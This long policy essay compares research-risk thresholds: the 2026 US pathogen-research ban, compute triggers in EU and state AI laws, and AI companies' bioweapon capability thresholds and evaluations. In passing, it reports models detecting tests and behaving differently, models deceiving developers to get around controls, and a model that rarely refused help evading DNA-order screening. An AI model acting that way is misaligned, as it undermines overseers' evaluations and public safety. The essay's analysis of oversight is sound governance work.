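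*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as replacing several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". It also states that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies will no longer judge their own work.

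Bhattacharya has the better argument, because a separate panel reduces the conflict of interest that NIAID had under P3CO. The government must name the panel's members, which HHS would not do for the old committee, and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The panel must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Calling it "third-party" is a slight exaggeration, because the funding agencies will set it up and officials will sit on it. A biosecurity commentator in Infection Control Today (2026) reasonably asked who would choose the members.

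The claim of clarity is harder to defend. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it much clearer than its predecessors, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He also cautiously supported the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. But he told *Science* that the new policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Because Lipsitch supports regulation, his criticism is hard to dismiss as self-interest.

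Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. There is little evidence about what its drafters intended, but its vague wording and five-year penalties could still have that effect. Gronvall also points out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, although the duty to halt and report does at least cover unexpected results.

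The American Society for Microbiology welcomed the advisory board's proposals in 2023 but was more critical of the ban. It said that shutting down such broad categories of research would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, saw some merit in holding foreign laboratories to American standards, but would rather spend money on safer facilities and training at home than prohibit research.

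The university offices that will apply the policy may make it even broader. The University of Colorado Boulder's *High-Risk Life Sciences Research* asks researchers to get in touch if a study could lead to any of the seven outcomes. It quotes the trigger's second part but doesn't make that part a condition for getting in touch. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a case, and the university can clear harmless projects itself. But if every university passed on everything it collected this way, the panel would receive a lot of ordinary microbiology.

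### What is in place

The policy sets two deadlines for guidance. Its opening section gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to universities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, as did press reports that the policy would start in mid-November. The drafters didn't explain the difference, but perhaps they wanted practical instructions for universities first and each department's full rules later.

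The review body was due within 90 days, on 18 October, or 26 October if counted from the policy's release. Universities have until 16 January to set up their own panels, name a contact official and begin annual training. The University of Michigan is adapting an existing form, in which certain answers prompt researchers to fill in a self-assessment, according to its *IBC Policies & Guidelines*.

In early September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the suspended projects as paused. By early December the shorter deadlines had passed, but the government appeared not to have published the guidance or named the review body. The ban is official policy, but the government does not yet seem to have a way to sort banned projects from permitted ones.

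The suspension that began in 2025 ends only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review body is in place. The tuberculosis and antibody projects don't have to change for it to end, and their researchers can do nothing to end it sooner. The 38-month pause that began in 2014 had the same kind of condition for ending.

An agency faces no penalty for missing its deadline, but researchers have to keep waiting. Congress wrote a default for late hazardous waste rules, and a similar one could have released the projects nobody considers a pandemic risk once the government missed its deadline. Without one, some projects will have waited about a year and a half before a 90-day review can begin, even if the guidance arrives by 16 January.

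## Training compute as a legal trigger for AI rules

Lawmakers writing rules for AI models have mostly chosen triggers they can count, such as training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The 2026 ban on pathogen research instead relies on scientists to judge what their own experiments might produce.

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, computer chips process a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Models with more parameters and more training text generally do better on a wide range of tasks, and both increase the number of operations needed for training. Training compute, the total number of these operations, is therefore a rough guide to a model's general ability.

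### Counting operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate the total. A developer can start from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the average share of that speed the chips reach. In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ operations.

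The developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For most large language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens needs about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. The legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are much higher. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take a little over three weeks to reach the first and ten times as long to reach the second.

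Training compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because developers can estimate it before a model exists, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. Nobody can test a model's abilities that early. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

Developers decide, within limits, which computation to count. If a developer uses another model to write 100 training texts and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the texts are public. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. The estimate can be off by up to 30 percent, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Developers report the figure themselves, as banks do with their capital ratios, but outsiders can at least compare it with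 the number of chips a company is known to have.

### A presumption in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still listed this figure in July 2026. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them.

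A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example with test scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the same category, so officials can correct the automatic trigger in either direction.

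A fixed threshold fits awkwardly with a definition that refers to the most advanced models. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. As more models pass the threshold, developers of those just over it will have a better case for exemption.

### Compute and revenue in three states

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the developer. They use revenue as a second indicator to decide how much a developer must do. A company above the compute threshold must publish a basic report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must include the company's own capability thresholds, which are the abilities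 that would lead it to add safeguards. The compute threshold therefore determines which companies must look for dangerous abilities, but not what they must do if they find one.

| State | Starts | Deadline for reporting incidents | Extra duties for larger developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | 15 days | Safety framework; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
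| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027, in stages | 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |

The California entries come from the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53*, 2025). An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standard for what companies disclose. They only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The incident reports are mostly a lagging indicator, because three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

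New York originally passed a tougher law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, published by the New York State Senate, drops the ban on release, defines large developers by revenue instead of computing spending, and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Its fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large developers.

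The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only one of the three that requires audits. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, which is different from checking whether its models are safe.

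A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to spare small companies, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a powerful model and owe only the basic duties because it has nothing on sale yet. A company whose sales rise sharply in January also remains in the lower tier until the next calendar year.

### The biological threshold of 2023

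The first American compute trigger came in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of certain powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but it was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

A thousandfold difference makes sense if a specialised model can be dangerous without being good at much else. But crossing the threshold triggered only a reporting requirement, and the threshold lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. None of the three state laws has a similar provision.

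### What the count leaves out

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses to answer a question. Newer models can work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that its o3-mini model solved about 60 percent of the problems from a school mathematics competition at its lowest effort setting and 87 percent at its highest. The training compute was the same at both settings. The extra computation adds to the cost of every question, but that cost is a weak safeguard against someone who needs only a few good answers.

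Distillation, or training one model on the output of a stronger one, is a bigger gap. In *s1*, a paper published early in 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an existing model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The retrained model solved 15 of 30 competition problems, up from 8. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. Under the Commission's hardware formula, assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the EU threshold. Thirty problems is a small test, but much of the gain came from computation that someone else had already done.

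When a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, the Commission's guidelines don't require it to count the compute that went into training the stronger model. It does have to count the compute used to generate the answers, unless they are public, but this is usually small. Generating text takes about a third as many operations per token as training on it. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore generate a trillion tokens with about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2 percent of the EU threshold. New York's original law counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million. The replacement dropped that clause.

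Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models, on mathematics and coding. R1 was built on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold. Distillation, which means training on another model's output, may partly explain the low figure, since OpenAI said it suspected DeepSeek of doing this with its models.

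Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when the EU adopted its law in mid-2024 would take about 7 × 10²³ in December 2026. Lawmakers would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models at a fixed level of danger. But because leading companies use more compute every year, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models would have to keep rising.

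The laws mostly aim to cover the most advanced models. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year how to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold to reflect better algorithms, and under the law's preamble, tests of ability should supplement it, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

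Specialised biology models fall outside these laws even when they are large. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA rather than ordinary text. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, using about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The smaller has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion letters, using about 10²³. Biden's order would have covered the larger version, and the smaller would have been almost exactly at the order's threshold.

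Neither is close to 10²⁶, and the rules might not apply to them even if they crossed it. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many kinds of task. The Commission's guidelines generally cover models that produce language, images or video, and exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. Training compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for safety reasons, and including them would hardly have changed the compute used.

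### A filter for deciding what to test

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because regulators can measure it early and cheaply, but that it shouldn't decide which safeguards a model needs. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor in 2025, also favours compute as a cheap way to screen models, and says it works best combined with other measures.

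In the 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk. Cohere sells models to businesses and had a stake in the outcome, but the figures above mostly support her first point.

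The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a false alarm does little harm if it only leads to testing. But using the threshold as a filter doesn't prevent missed alarms. A model below the threshold may never be tested by outsiders, so nobody learns that the filter failed. The states have nevertheless combined light requirements with the highest threshold, and reduced the duties of companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

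### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed a federal law that would use compute as a filter in this way and also let the government stop releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its CEO, Amodei, wrote that the company had supported the three state laws because it was too early for anything stronger than transparency rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for rules like those for aircraft, under which a government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests.

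Under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, the law would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold, and the spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no products to sell. Anthropic notes that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on abilities may make sense.

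Covered companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to bring in an outside evaluator with no financial interest in them. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors.

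The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking releases, and offers a range of options. An agency could act if a company skipped the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from political interference, but enforcement would then depend heavily on the quality of the evaluators.

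Anthropic has a large commercial interest in these rules. Its sales were running at roughly $47 billion a year in late May 2026, according to R&D World. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that it had filed a draft for a stock market listing earlier in June and released a new model the same week. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

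The charge that the rules would favour established companies is weaker against the thresholds than against the power to block releases. Small companies would be exempt, and an evaluator's fee is minor for a company that spends $1 billion a year on research. But a delayed release could hurt a challenger more than an established company with other models already on sale. The power to block could also be harder on developers that publish their models for anyone to download, since they can't withdraw a model if a regulator later objects. Random assignment of evaluators and quick access to the courts would reduce the danger of favouritism, but Anthropic lists both only as options.

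The proposal would not cover a group like the Arc Institute, since Evo 2 is below the compute threshold and a non-profit is unlikely to meet either financial test. Biological weapons are nonetheless the first of the four risks on Anthropic's list. The framework relies on its second part to address dangers from outside the largest companies. That part asks governments to prepare for biological attacks from any source, for example by having companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders.

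## AI company thresholds for biological weapons

The three state laws require large developers to publish the model abilities that would lead them to add safeguards, but each company decides what those abilities are. AI companies had begun writing such rules for themselves in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls them if-then commitments. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the general form, in which a developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it must have ready if a model has that ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it.

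Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. If its help would give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer would have to ensure that even a determined user couldn't get that help. The developer would also have to make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not release the model, or even store it.

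### The wording

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and appears to be the latest version, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few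 hundred.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar pair of thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives novices with some relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process using connected laboratory equipment without human involvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one threshold, which a model reaches if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

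| Company | Threshold | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic training make known weapons | Filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for finding ways round the filters, security against theft |
| Anthropic | Replacing rare experts on new weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; policy advice to governments |
| OpenAI | High | Adequate safeguards before release; security against theft |
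| OpenAI | Critical | Adequate safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Helping people with low to medium resources | Security against theft; a reviewed argument before general release that the risk is acceptable |

A threshold defined by uplift also needs a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with the one before it and never find a large increase. If five successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by 30 percent, that chance would end up 3.7 times as high as it was at the start.

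### Ruling out an ability

The ideal test would give ordinary people a model and ask them to build a weapon, but nobody can run such a test. Of the substitutes Karnofsky describes, the closest is a laboratory trial in which volunteers attempt similar tasks with harmless materials, some with the model and some without. The cheapest and most common is a set of questions that are easier than the real task.

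A model that can't answer questions like these would make a poor adviser, but one that can might still fail to get a novice through months of laboratory work. Such questions were enough while models scored badly. But in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their fields.

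A score can also be too high because the model saw the answers in its training text, or too low because nobody prompted it skilfully. Anthropic usually tests a version of the model without trained refusals, because a refusal could be mistaken for ignorance. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance (Anthropic 2026). Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could, and may then behave differently.

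Newer tests are designed to be closer to actual research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The results were unpublished, so the model can't have memorised them. But 21 results is a small test, and a model's skill at predicting experiments is still a proxy for the help it could give someone doing them.

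### Acting without proof in 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Instead, its staff would have to make the case that a model was still far enough from the threshold before releasing it without stricter safeguards.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was the first model to fail this requirement. In one trial, people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, with eight to ten people in each group. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift below 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and the result was under that limit. But with so few people the true figure could easily have been higher, and the company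 said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It switched on the stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, without concluding that they were necessary.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed those safeguards so that they no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is plausible, but when a company changes its safeguards just before they take effect, it becomes harder for outsiders to trust later changes.

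OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat its new agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its threshold.

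These were discretionary triggers that fired early, which is unusual. Officials with a similar choice over bank capital mostly did nothing. The difference is probably that the response here was less burdensome. Filters annoy some users and use some computing power, but Anthropic later described the cost to its business as reasonable, and it could still sell the model.

### Trials with novices

The largest trial of AI's effect on laboratory work found much less uplift than tests of written plans. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

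The details are less reassuring. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On the task with the largest gap, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it. Only nine people finished, so the main measure had little chance of showing a moderate effect in either direction.

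Researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave novices sets of difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some sets. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts with only the internet were also scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Most of the novices with AI said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

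Both results can be true because AI seems to help much more with knowing what to do than with doing it by hand. A company that tests only knowledge will therefore overstate the danger from novices, at least for models of that generation. The laboratory trial is better evidence about weapons, but it measured typical volunteers working for eight weeks, and a threshold of this kind has to consider someone unusually able and persistent.

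Trials for the higher threshold are much smaller, because they need experts. One Anthropic trial for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of AI models. In another, on new chemical weapons, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Participants in that trial rated the uplift as moderate and felt the model had made up for expertise they lacked. The model also made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones.

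In a review of the evidence for the next model, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objects that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on exercises like these, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. This is a serious weakness because one unusually good or bad chemist among three can change the result, and because Anthropic's conclusion depends on the model not helping much, which is hard to establish with small trials.

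### "Far more ambiguous"

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reviewed two and a half years of its policy and concluded that predefined capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the biological risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a trial ended.

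Laboratory trials are too slow to serve as the trigger for safeguards. The Active Site trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. A company that waited for a trial before adding safeguards would have sold several newer models in the meantime, and the results would describe a model that people may have stopped using. A trial can still show how well quick tests predict what people do in a laboratory, and that lesson may apply to later models.

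The ambiguity affected Anthropic's influence on others more than its own safeguards, which it switched on anyway. The company had hoped that when it reached a threshold, it could show governments and competitors the evidence and persuade them to act too, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument.

### The change of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy alongside this review. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened with a public commitment not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new version dropped that language. Karnofsky, whose primer had recommended pausing if safeguards weren't ready, led the rewrite.

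Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and remained committed to keeping them at least as strong, but it changed its planned response to more capable models. For example, it had committed to security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model. It turned that commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. In exchange, the company promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

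Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some of its planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Governments had also moved slowly, so Anthropic could not count on them to make its competitors take the same precautions.

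A footnote in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

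Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise, or of letting people believe the promise was firmer than Anthropic meant it to be. The second charge seems fair. The commitment was in the opening sentences and the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the pause was binding.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later became more positive. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that reporting such risks will cause less alarm than breaking a commitment would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. They welcome the reports,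 especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, but note that the company still sets its own goals and assesses its own work.

Their verdict is reasonable about honesty but may be too generous about the effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had none. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Bank regulators who adopted a positive neutral buffer made their default stricter instead.

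The remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by a separate threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore pass both biological thresholds without triggering any duty to delay. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may still pause at its own discretion.

### The incentive not to declare

Another argument for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company runs the tests, interprets them and faces the consequences. Banks short of capital have the same incentive when they estimate their own risks, and the Gujarat auditors had it because their clients were the firms they audited.

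Ambiguous tests make this worse, as a calculation with made-up figures shows. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, and suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed alarm does 99. Society benefits from declaring the threshold reached when 99p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1 percent. If the company would bear all the harm from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a missed one, it benefits only when 9.9p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 9 percent. If the response is a pause that makes a false alarm ten times as harmful, society's cutoff rises to about 9 percent, and the company's rises to about 50 percent because its condition becomes 9.9p > 10(1 − p).

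So a company may sincerely add filters on weak evidence, as all this suggests Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, and still demand strong evidence before it pauses. This can happen without anyone falsifying results if people prefer the convenient interpretation when tests support several.

There are two ways to reduce a company's incentive to understate risk. One is to make the response less burdensome for the company, as Anthropic has done. This should make its reports franker, but it also means that a frank report leads to less action. The other is to let someone else judge the risk. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time. Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval,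 and they can't have a financial interest in the company.

### The higher threshold

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the new-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes to replace most world-class experts. However, it could probably speed up a well-funded expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

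Whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold depended on the threshold's wording. In March 2025 the policy described a model that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, and Mythos 5 may well have met that description. By June 2026 the test was whether the model could replace scarce experts. Anthropic had last revised that wording on 26 May, to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version excludes other ways a model could contribute.

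Anthropic may have had good reasons to change the definition, since almost any useful research tool speeds up an expert team. But a threshold does little to constrain a company that rewrites it a few weeks before having to apply it. The EcoHealth growth condition was crude, but neither side could redefine "ten times" while the experiment was running.

Anthropic added safeguards despite this finding. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters that pass advanced biology questions to a weaker model, and kept the unrestricted version for vetted users. It admitted that a determined and well-funded government would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted model, for instance by stealing it. The company rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

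Later releases have followed the same pattern. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions again placed the model above the lower threshold and below the higher one, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the same split between a public model with biology safeguards and one for approved organisations. OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models, also released in November, are rated High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

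### Whether the safeguards worked

A company can declare a threshold reached and still fail to carry out the response. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the bioweapon filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover its contractors' exchanges with its models until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger, but the gap lasted eleven months. Outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report, where it also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. That is some evidence for Williams and Freund's view that the reports are worth having.

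Filters can also block too much. Anthropic favoured wide coverage over precision so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Two months later it cut biology blocks by about 85 percent, while continuing to bar sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Most of the original blocks were apparently false alarms, and each one delayed a legitimate user or sent them to a weaker model. The cut would be more reassuring if someone outside the company had checked that the remaining filters still catch what they should.

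Outside testers can find such faults when they get access in time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities and no "distinct step change". More importantly, it found a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards, which combine the model's trained refusals with separate filters. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

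## A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's biological thresholds concern what a model could help outsiders do. Its policy also has a threshold for its models' work inside the company, where they do a growing share of the work of building better models. Faster AI research makes every other danger arrive sooner, while most safeguards take as long to build as before.

### Two years of progress in one

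Until February 2026, a model reached Anthropic's first AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. This was hard to judge, because a model can be far better than a junior researcher at some parts of the job and hopeless at others. When Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, it changed the test to whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

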